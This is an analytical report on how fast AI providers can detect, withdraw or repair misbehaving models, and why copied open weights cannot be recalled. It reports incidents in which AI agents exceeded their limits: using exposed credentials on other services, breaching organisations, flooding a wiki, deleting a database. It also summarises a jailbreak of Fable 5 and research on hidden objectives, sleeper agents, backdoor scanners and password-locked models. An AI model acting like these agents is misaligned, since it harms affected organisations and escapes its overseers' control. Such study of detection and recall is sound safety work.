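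OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. So the breach came to light through the provider's records, seven or eight weeks late.

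The known extent of the problem grew as OpenAI searched its records. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. By the October hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. It was searching some 50 petabytes of data for more incidents, using about 7,000 processors at a cost of over $500,000 a day. The two statements cover different kinds of incident, so they don't measure the growth exactly. The scale of the search suggests that OpenAI could not find every incident simply by searching a log.

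Outsiders found one case before OpenAI disclosed it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The wiki's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June. According to Fortune (2026), the posts stopped abruptly after visits from addresses connected with OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down. If they are right, OpenAI knew well before the public did. OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not disclosed the episode.

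Less is known about how long Anthropic took to notice its models' breaches. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the breaches dated back to April and happened during misconfigured evaluations. They involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July but may have known about some of them well before then, so it took at most 120 days to notice them.

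Customers are harmed by delays both in detecting a problem and in disclosing it. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report from November, notes that companies still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. Australia plans a bill for 2027 that would make them report misaligned behaviour immediately and would also require assessments of open models.

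### Inspecting open weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on any number of inputs, inspect its internal activity and repeat another researcher's test on the same version. An API customer can only send requests, and the provider may change the model between tests.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested how much access to the weights and training data helps people detect a model's hidden objective. Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover what it had been trained to do. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team with only API access failed. Four teams is a small sample, and users of most open-weight models don't have the training data.

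Outsiders have also found a real flaw in a popular open-weight model. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek-R1, which it ran on its own machines so that no provider's filters could affect the answers. The model wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no politically sensitive terms. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, this rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike suggested that the flaw might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, much as training on insecure code had side effects in the experiments on emergent misalignment. It did not claim that DeepSeek had intended this.

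No ordinary user would have noticed. To reliably tell a rate of 19% from one of 27.2%, a tester needs about 400 programs written with the political term and 400 without, and has to think of trying Tibet. The finding came ten months after the model's release, much longer than OpenAI needed to trace the Hugging Face attack. But the developer had no say in whether the finding became public, and once CrowdStrike had published the prompts' content, anyone could check it.

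Scanners are meant to find a planted trigger that the tester doesn't already know. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, describes a scanner that relies on two traits of models with such triggers. These models tend to memorise the training examples that planted the trigger, so a tester can get them to repeat fragments, and their internal activity follows an unusual pattern when the trigger is present. The paper reports few false alarms on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The method needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces much the same output, and has not been tried on the largest open-weight models.

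Another method, which takes less computation, uses a probe to read a model's internal activity while it works. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested this on models from the Sleeper Agents experiments. Given one prompt on which the model was about to misbehave and one on which it wasn't, the probe correctly picked out the first more than 99% of the time. But it detects a problem only once the trigger has appeared, so it can monitor a running agent but can't help find the trigger beforehand. Both methods were tested on tendencies that researchers had planted, and one that arose by accident may look different.

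Scanning every modified model would be difficult even with a good scanner, because there are so many. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the roughly 150,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face had a harmful trigger, and that a scanner caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones. It would find about 14 of the 15 harmful models and raise about 1,500 false alarms. Scanning the few base models that most people use is far more practical, since one result covers every unmodified copy. Only the provider, or someone it gives access to, can scan an API model.

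### Reading the evidence after an attack

Hugging Face's own investigation depended on an open-weight model. Its staff first gave the attack logs to leading models behind commercial APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of malicious commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on the company's own machines. The model processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, and the analysis did not send the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack, but says it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

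On 16 July, however, Hugging Face still could not tell whether the attacker's model was hosted or open-weight, because the logs recorded what the agents had done but not which model they ran on. Only OpenAI could answer this, from its own records, and it did so four days later. If the agents had been running on a downloaded model on rented servers, the investigators would have had to identify whoever was running it, and that person might have kept no records or been unwilling to come forward.

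## How fast can a provider change or withdraw an API model everywhere?

An API provider that knows about a fault can withdraw the model from its own customers within hours. Repairing the model takes longer, because the provider has to find the cause, fix it and check the fix. Most quick measures limit the harm but leave the fault in the weights.

### From blocking a key to retraining

The quickest measure is to revoke an account or an API key, the token that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. This changes one record and should take effect within minutes. It works against a person who misuses the model, but if the model itself is at fault, every other customer can still use it. The provider also cannot cancel the agent's other credentials, which the customer or its suppliers issued.

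A filter covers all customers at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's filters, or classifiers, as smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look dangerous. A provider can tighten an existing filter quickly, though training a new one may take weeks. Filters work best when the harmful output is easy to recognise or the trigger is a known phrase. A filter could have stopped the command that deleted PocketOS's database only by blocking deletions in general.

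Changing the system prompt can also take only hours. The Python instruction that brought out misaligned answers in GPT-4o suggests that a prompt's wording can make a large difference, presumably for better as well as for worse. But the provider writes the system prompt only for its own products, such as ChatGPT. API customers write their own, so a corrected prompt may never reach the agents with the most access.

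A provider can take faulty weights out of use by sending requests to another model. It can do this quickly in its own apps if the second model is already running and has spare capacity. Switching API customers is harder because their software may depend on how the first model behaves.

When a provider restores an earlier version of a model, customers don't need to change anything because they have already used that version under the same name. Restoring it removes whatever the latest update added, but not faults that were already in the earlier version.

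Retraining is the only one of these measures that changes the disposition itself, and it is usually the slowest. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an ordinary update to GPT-4o. The company trained a pretrained base model on ideal responses, then had it answer prompts and rewarded the answers that scored well on several measures. Next it ran automatic evaluations, had experts try the model, checked its safety and compared it with the old version on a small group of users. OpenAI released five such major updates in about a year. A planted disposition can survive safety training, so the provider would also need a test that brings out hidden dispositions to know whether retraining had worked.

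### Restoring an earlier GPT-4o

OpenAI used several of these measures in turn to deal with an excessively flattering GPT-4o update. It began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use had made it clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

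The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 29 April that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day. The faulty version was therefore in use for up to five days, of which the rollback took only about one.

The rollback worked because the previous version had not gone through the training that introduced the fault. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the reward signal that limited flattery. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the flattery had come from the pretrained base, going back one version would not have removed it.

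The fault was also easy to see, so OpenAI knew which update had caused it. If the fault had been a disposition that stayed hidden for a year, OpenAI would have had to work out how many versions to go back, and the last version without it might have been too old for customers to accept.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The best-measured withdrawal took place in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. With this jailbreak, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

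The US government learned of the report and applied export controls to both models. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred every foreign national from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Its other models stayed available.

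In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, software developer Willison (2026) recorded when his own access ended. At 9:01 pm he wrote that he could still use Fable 5. He then ran a script that prompted it through the API about once a minute. The script got its last answer at 9:57 pm and an error at 9:59 pm, 4 hours 38 minutes after the order.

Anthropic posted its suspension notice at 00:50 UTC, according to the outage tracker IsDown (2026). Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026) dates the notice to 13 June, which makes it 8:50 pm Eastern on the 12th. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also sells access to Claude. The copy of its notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) is marked 01:26, with no time zone. Netlify, a web-hosting company whose gateway forwards customers' requests to AI models, posted its notice the next morning,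 according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

| Eastern time | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order | 0 |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic announces that it has suspended access | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 | 3 h 40 min |
| 9:26 pm, if AWS's time is UTC | AWS announces that it is revoking access | 4 h 5 min |
| 9:57 pm | Willison's script gets its last answer | 4 h 36 min |
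| 9:59 pm | The script gets an error | 4 h 38 min |
| 10:03 pm | Anthropic reports errors on Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 h 42 min |
| 13 June, 4:25 am | Netlify reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing | 11 h 4 min |

Willison measured one account, and other customers may have lost access earlier or later. He could still use the model for more than an hour after Anthropic announced the suspension, so a provider's announcement does not reliably show when a model stopped. The 4 hours 38 minutes also include three and a half hours before the announcement, part of which Anthropic presumably spent reading the order and deciding how to comply. The technical work may have taken much less time.

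According to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic told users that Fable 5 sessions already under way in Claude's own apps would end with an error, and that new ones would run on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8. API requests would fail until developers changed their software to use another model. The error Willison received suggested Opus 4.8. Unless its software switched models automatically, an agent built on the API would therefore have stopped, which is the safer result if the model is misaligned.

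This withdrawal was easier than one prompted by misalignment might be. Anthropic had a legal order that took effect immediately, so its staff did not have to judge whether the problem was serious, as OpenAI's staff had to before the attack on Hugging Face. Fable 5 was also only three days old, so most customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before. It would be harder to decide to withdraw a model that thousands of companies had built into their systems over a year, though the technical steps might be much the same.

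Anthropic thought the order was a mistake, arguing that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. A provider that believed its model was sabotaging customers might act faster. Once a provider has decided to stop a model, it probably needs a few hours to do so, but the decision could take much longer.

### From stopping to repairing

Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

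The 19 days include talks with the government, which lifted the controls on 30 June, so Anthropic may have finished the filter earlier. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 sooner, after the government approved this on 26 June. Anthropic is the source for both the 99% figure and the claim that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, and it had an interest in getting its product back on sale.

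The figure also covers only one technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, somebody who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It expects people to find other jailbreaks, and set the filter to block many probably harmless requests so that a small gap would expose little.

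This kind of repair suits a jailbreak better than a harmful disposition. A filter can look for a jailbreak in what the user sends, but a misaligned agent may take its harmful step in the middle of an ordinary task, with a command that looks like the ones before it. Anthropic does not mention retraining Fable 5, so the weights that returned on 1 July were probably the ones it had withdrawn, in which case any fault in them would have remained.

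Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It scores how much a technique adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports day and night. This should speed up the first hours of a response. But the scale covers only jailbreaks, and doesn't cover when a provider should withdraw a model that misbehaves unprompted.

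### A fallback from the same family

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 have the same developer, so they may have the same fault. In Anthropic's tests, every model it tried could produce the same demonstration code as Fable 5. These included Opus 4.8, several older Claude models, two OpenAI models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic used the result to argue that Fable 5 was not unusually dangerous, but it also means moving users to Opus 4.8 did not remove the ability that had alarmed the government.

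Unrelated models had the skill too, so the test is no evidence that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 have the same hidden dispositions. Subliminal learning between models with the same starting weights is the stronger reason for concern. The provider knows which of its models are closely related and can choose a more distantly related one as a fallback, but customers have to rely on the provider's choice.

Suppose that 10,000 agents all move to one fallback model that has a 10% chance of having the fault, so there is a 10% chance that all of them remain affected. If half move instead to an unrelated model that also has a 10% chance of having the fault, the chance that all 10,000 remain affected falls to 1%, but the chance that at least 5,000 do rises to 19%. The expected number that remain affected is 1,000 either way.

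A fallback model also has to handle the extra traffic. The errors on Opus 4.8 appeared four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5. IsDown doesn't give a cause, and it lists six other incidents involving Opus 4.8 in the previous two weeks, or about one every 56 hours. At that rate, an unrelated incident within minutes of the switch would be quite a coincidence, so a rush of diverted users seems a likelier cause. The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reports that on 23 June, with Fable 5 still withdrawn, several Claude models had errors at once, affecting the API, the Claude Code programming tool and other products. Customers whose only fallback was another Claude model could have lost that too.

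Many businesses already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they could switch from one company's model to the other's. But an agent that works well with one model may need new prompts and testing with another.

### Dated versions and resellers

Providers promise to keep a model's dated versions available for a set time. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives 9 June 2027 as the model's earliest end-of-life date, with a "legacy period" of at least six months. Such a promise doesn't prevent an emergency withdrawal, since Anthropic withdrew the model three days after its launch. But keeping old versions available complicates repairs, because a customer on an old version avoids faults introduced by later updates but also misses later fixes. If a fault is in the base model that the versions share, the provider has to repair or withdraw every version it still supports.

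Cloud companies that resell a model add another step, because they run it on their own servers. AWS wrote that Anthropic had "asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. If the time on its notice is UTC, AWS complied at about the same time as Anthropic acted. Netlify's late notice probably made no difference to safety, because its gateway sends requests on to the provider, so its customers lost access once Anthropic stopped answering.

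The model's return through resellers was less even. Anthropic restored its own services on 1 July and promised to do the same on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese company Classmethod, reports tests on AWS's AI service that afternoon, Japanese time. Requests through an American route worked, but a global route returned errors. A third interface returned a model-not-found error in all five regions tried. Classmethod couldn't establish why, and the third interface may never have offered the model.

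Uneven access does little harm if the provider withdraws a model before releasing a repaired version, because customers who get the repair late through a reseller have no model in the meantime. If the provider repairs the model without withdrawing it, those customers keep using the faulty version until the reseller updates it.

### Networks the provider cannot reach

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) makes Anthropic's claim that it cannot control Claude remotely on military networks much more credible. Judge Rita Lin wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access once its technology is deployed in a national security system, and that the government had backed away from its claim to the contrary. The claim no longer rests on Anthropic's filing alone, because both sides now accept it.

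The order also describes the safeguards on Claude Gov, the version for national security users. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic bans uses such as lethal autonomous warfare by contract but has no technical means of enforcing the ban. So on such a network, Anthropic cannot revoke a key, tighten a filter or switch to another model. AI News reports that, according to Anthropic's representative Ramasamy, the company can deliver updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider. A repaired version would reach these users only after the customer accepted and installed it, and there is no public figure for how long that takes.

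On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. This need not conflict with Judge Lin's finding, since a model could refuse a task because of how its developer trained it, without anyone intervening from outside.

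The same is true of a harmful disposition. A developer without remote access cannot change the model later, but whatever training put into the weights is already on the network. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, but that is little reassurance if all of them could have hidden faults.

### What an agent has already done

Withdrawing a model stops it from issuing new commands but does not undo earlier ones. An agent may have deleted data, copied secrets, created accounts, loosened access rules or added code to a product. Any script it scheduled will keep running without the model. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for any provider to intervene. After the July attack, Hugging Face had to replace its stolen credentials itself, and stopping OpenAI's agents would not have made them safe.

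Replacing the model may not end the faulty agent's plan. Agent software often stores notes from earlier steps, and the new model may read them and continue the work. An organisation that suspects sabotage would do better to start a fresh agent with an empty memory and new credentials, and to check the old agent's changes before anyone relies on them.

That check needs a record of what the agent did. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so it can investigate jailbreaks, and the data could also help customers trace an agent's actions. But if an agent had been quietly creating accounts for six months, about five months of its requests would be missing unless the customer had kept its own logs.

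## What can be done about open weights that have already been copied?

A provider that serves its own model can shut it down everywhere at any time. The developer of an open-weight model cannot, because each downloaded copy is a file on somebody else's machine. The file works without contacting anyone, so the developer cannot change or delete it remotely. Özcan and colleagues conclude that nobody can recall such a model after release. The NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, came to the same view in 2024.

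The remaining option is to get the owners of the copies, or the companies they depend on, to stop using the file.

### Who can reach a copy

Hugging Face could take down a model's page within minutes, which would stop new downloads from that page. Existing copies would keep working, except on machines that download the weights again each time they start, as some rented servers do. Derivatives would also stay up, and many of the roughly 150,000 Qwen derivatives on the site contain a full set of weights. Only the small LoRA add-ons would be useless to newcomers who could no longer get the base model.

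The developer could also publish a corrected version. Hugging Face's standard loading software checks for a newer file under the same name unless the operator has specified a version, so some copies would update automatically at the next restart. Careful operators specify a version to avoid unannounced changes, so they would get the correction only when they chose to install it.

A corrected base model does not repair a fine-tuned copy. The copy's owner could try adding their fine-tuning changes to the corrected weights, without retraining. If w is the old base weights, c the developer's correction and a the owner's changes, the new weights would be w + c + a. This would probably work if c is small, but someone would have to test the result.

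Users also depend on the developer for the correction itself. Anyone who finds a flaw in open-source software can write a fix and offer it to the project, which then passes it on to everyone. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, argue that this does not carry over to open weights, because outsiders lack the training data and cannot predict how changing the weights will affect the rest of the model. If a flaw comes from the architecture or the training data, users may have to ask the developer to fix it, much as they would with a proprietary model.

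Users who have already copied open weights are not entirely helpless, since ordinary fine-tuning on clean data has switched off simple planted triggers in small models. But the researchers who did this knew the trigger and could check whether it still worked, while an owner who suspects an unknown disposition has no such check.

Commercial hosts are the closest thing to a central channel for replacing copied weights. A host can replace a model for all its customers in a day or so, and persuading ten hosts is much easier than persuading ten thousand companies. This works better for large models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has at least 2 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. At 4 bits per weight, 2 trillion weights take up a terabyte, so running a copy requires at least 13 Nvidia H100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory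 each. At $25,000 per processor, they cost about $325,000, not including servers. Few organisations will buy that much hardware, although some will rent it, so a handful of hosts probably run most of the copies in use. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on a gaming computer, so hosts may run only a few percent of its copies.

Developers of programs that run models, such as Ollama, could add a warning about listed files or block them from loading. There seems to be no case yet of anyone doing this because a model misbehaved. Ollama's app for Mac and Windows downloads its own updates, so a block could spread quickly on personal computers, but owners of Linux servers have to install the new version themselves. Anyone who disagreed could keep the old version or, since the code is public, remove the block.

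Such a list would need a way to identify the model. The simplest method compares fingerprints, short codes computed from a file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. The list could still cover the quantised copies that most people download by including their fingerprints, but this method fails for privately fine-tuned and merged copies.

Casper and colleagues review better ways of identifying related models. Some researchers have reconstructed a model's family tree from the weights alone, but covering all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and the methods do not yet handle merged models with several parents. Developers can also hide an identifying watermark in a model, but current watermarks can become undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning or merging.

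Finally, owners can disconnect their own copies, and sometimes the company that rents them the machine can do it. SentinelLABS notes that cloud providers can disable a server or revoke its credentials, but that on home networks and small rented servers there may be nobody with the contractual or legal authority to act. The largest cloud companies held 32% of the exposed hosts in its census, which is roughly the most that a few companies could shut down. Where the researchers could not identify the network, there might be no address to send a warning to. On an isolated network, only the owner can disconnect the copy.

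### How long old versions last

A faulty copy also goes out of use when its owner switches to a newer model for unrelated reasons. People who pay per request switch quickly, as OpenRouter users did when they dropped Llama in 2025 without a scandal to prompt them.

No comparable measurement exists for people who run their own copies, but the SentinelLABS census suggests that owners add new models without deleting the old ones. The average number of models per observed host rose from three in March to four by the September–December period. Home and telecom machines stored more models than others but were less often running one when scanned. An idle file does no harm, but an agent configured to use an old model may keep using it.

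The labels in the census are a less reliable guide to a model's age than they appear. SentinelLABS ranks a family called "Qwen2" second without listing the releases it covers. Ollama normally labels models by architecture, so Qwen2.5, which came out later in 2024, has the same label as Qwen2, as do several small models that DeepSeek built on Qwen in January 2025. The "Llama" label also covers several generations and some models from other developers. If SentinelLABS used Ollama's labels, as the name "Qwen2" suggests, then Llama's first place is weak evidence that old models remain on these machines.

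Ordinary software provides a rough base rate for how quickly people fix copies they already have. Log4j is a free component that a huge number of Java programs use to log their activity. In December 2021 its maintainers disclosed a flaw, nicknamed Log4Shell, that let an attacker run commands on a machine by getting it to log a certain line of text. They released a fix at once, and governments and the press told everyone to install it. Ten days later, organisations had fixed an average of about 45% of their affected cloud resources, according to the cloud-security company Wiz.

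Two years later, the security company Veracode scanned some 38,000 applications that used Log4j and found that 2.8% still had a version vulnerable to Log4Shell. Another 32% used version 1.2, which did not have this flaw but stopped receiving fixes in 2015. Among the applications on version 2, about 4% were still exposed. Veracode's customers pay to have their software checked, so the share among all applications using Log4j was probably higher. Sonatype, which runs the main public store of Java components, reported that about 13% of Log4j downloads in 2025 were of vulnerable versions. Automated builds inflate download counts, as they do on Hugging Face.

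Even a small share of unreplaced copies matters because those copies stay in use so long. Suppose 96% of owners replace a faulty model after 30 days on average, and the other 4% after two years. Averaged over all the original copies, the first group adds about 29 days of exposure per copy (0.96 × 30), and the second adds about the same (0.04 × 730).

In some ways models should do worse than Log4j.

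- The new Log4j did the same job as the old one. A new model answers every request a little differently, so a company has to retest its prompts and agents before switching, and may find that some of them no longer work.
- Installing the new Log4j removed the flaw, and a scanner could confirm it. Nobody can yet confirm that a corrected model has lost a hidden disposition.
- Attackers were using Log4Shell within days, which gave owners an urgent reason to act. A disposition that waits for a rare trigger gives them none until it is too late.

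Users may replace copied models faster than they replaced Log4j, for two reasons. Log4j was often buried inside other products, and many owners did not know they had it, whereas someone who installs a language model usually knows which one it is. Models also improve so fast that many users want to replace them anyway. A company that maintains its agents might therefore move to a new model within weeks or months. For abandoned installations, the better guide seems to be the 32% still using a version of Log4j that had been unsupported for eight years.

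The table gives rough estimates of what each means could reach. Only the 32% comes directly from a measurement.

| Means | Share of existing copies it could reach | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the files from Hugging Face | Probably under 5% | At the next restart |
| Publishing a corrected version | At best about half within weeks and over 90% in two years, as with Log4j; probably less | Weeks to years |
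| Commercial hosts switching | A few percent for a small model; perhaps most copies in use for the very largest | Days |
| Blocks in the software that runs models | Perhaps a quarter of exposed hosts, mostly personal computers | Weeks |
| Cloud companies disabling machines | Up to 32% of exposed hosts | Days, if their contracts allow it |
| Owners disconnecting their own copies | In principle all; in practice, those whose owners hear of the fault and believe it | Minutes after the decision |

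The estimate for blocks starts from the 32% of exposed hosts on home and telecom networks and assumes that three-quarters of them have both self-updating software and a file on the list. The percentages can't be added because the groups overlap. They also count every copy equally, though one copy at a commercial host may serve more agents with access to company systems than thousands of copies on home computers.

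### Limits built into the weights

Nobody can recall copied weights, so some researchers try to limit a model's capabilities before it is released. Most of this work addresses misuse, such as retraining a model to help with weapons, so it is only indirectly relevant when the model itself is at fault. Casper and colleagues cover the main approaches.

One option is to filter dangerous material out of the training data from the start, because models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining and removing it afterwards is difficult. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues did this for biological threats with a filter that needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. The resulting models withstood thousands of steps of retraining, each a single adjustment of the weights. They could still answer questions about biological threats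 when given a textbook or scientific paper that contained the answer. A filter that OpenAI tried for gpt-oss was ineffective.

Filtering seems to work when it removes a whole field of science, but Casper and colleagues report that it does not make safeguards more durable when it targets simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to refuse harmful requests. A harmful disposition is a tendency rather than a body of knowledge, so it is probably among the things filtering is worst at preventing.

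Another approach is to train the model so that later retraining fails to bring back a harmful ability. Developers often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples or more. When others have tested them, most have failed within dozens of retraining steps, and the best have lasted several hundred. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so Casper and colleagues expect these techniques at best to make harmful retraining more of a nuisance.

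If someone produced weights that resisted all retraining, those weights would also be harder to repair. An owner who discovered a bad disposition could not train it away. A method that blocked only harmful changes would avoid this problem, but nobody has shown how to do that reliably.

An expiry date or activation key would come closer to a recall, but an owner can delete the check if it sits in the software around the model. A developer could instead use a planted trigger, training the model to stop working after a certain date. However, the model can get the date only from its input, which the owner controls.

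In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested something like an activation key while studying how well evaluators can bring out hidden abilities. They trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. A few good examples of the hidden skill were often enough to restore it fully without the password, and sometimes restored other locked skills too. Such a lock is poor protection against an owner who wants to keep using the model, but it might still work if the owner has forgotten that the model is running, since nobody would be there to remove it. Other measures miss these abandoned copies, so a weak expiry mechanism could be more useful against accidental faults than against misuse.

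Stronger controls would, in theory, let a developer cut off users. The developer could tie a model to particular secure processors, keep some of its layers on a server, or release it in encrypted form and keep sole control of the step that encrypts each user's input. But secure processors are a barrier for developers and users with little money. Split models are slow, because their two parts must exchange messages for every word, and attackers can rebuild a small missing part. Existing encryption frameworks handle models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times too few. Casper and colleagues don't count any of these three approaches as open weights in the usual sense, because the user can't run the whole model alone. They treat them as possible stages before a full release, when a developer can still change its mind.

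Few developers report using these measures. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most-downloaded open-weight language models of 2025. Six sets of documents mentioned safety-related data curation, some in a sentence or two. Only OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss described tests of what happens when someone retrains the model to do harm. None mentioned training models to resist tampering, releasing them in stages or tracing copies. Developers may do more than they document, but they have little commercial reason to make their models harder to modify.

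### What the law can order

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have barred developers from training the most expensive models until they could shut them down completely. Open-source developers objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. The final text limited the requirement to training and to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so a developer could have met it by switching off its own servers while downloaded copies kept running. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

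The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper, because the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it, under the European Commission's *Article 93*. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, withdrawal and recall are for the most extreme cases. The AI Office may first hold a formal dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

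The Act defines a recall for AI systems, but not for models, as any measure *aiming* to get a system back or disable it. Because the measure only has to aim at this, the developer of an open-weight model could comply by taking down its files, warning users and asking hosts to stop, even if most copies survived. But the order goes to the provider, not to the thousands of people who hold copies. For an API model, the same order would end use throughout the EU within hours.

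Export controls are a third possibility. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For a model that is already public, the most likely chokepoint is commercial hosts, because they are few, have business interests to protect and run large, hard-to-hide machines.

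US rules have so far not restricted open weights. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* says a January 2025 rule restricted exports of the most powerful models' weights but exempted publicly available ones. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says this gap exists because weights can't be contained once published, and adds that the government is not enforcing the licensing category for weights anyway. The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline therefore had no equivalent for downloadable models. Just Security, an online law and policy forum, has published an argument that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

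American politicians have since called for making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, Lawfare reported in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Liability would probably make American hosts drop a model within days, so it could be used to remove a faulty one. But if it covered every Chinese model all the time, customers who wanted those models would have to run their own copies, and the hosts could no longer fix faults for them.

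Chinese export controls could affect the supply of corrections to open weights. On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, with public comment open until 15 November. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the thresholds for models: at least 2 trillion parameters, training that took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or a place among the world's top ten. The restrictions would not cover API access. The Straits Times reports that they would also not cover open-source technology that is already public, and that exports involving open-source AI would get simpler procedures, such as automatic licences.

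A corrected version of a large Chinese model would be a new set of weights that is not yet public, so its developer might need a licence to publish it while the faulty version stayed freely available. Much depends on how officials interpret the draft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must already register before exporting, and that it is still unclear what counts as exporting a model. Automatic licences might make the delay negligible.

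### What owners gain

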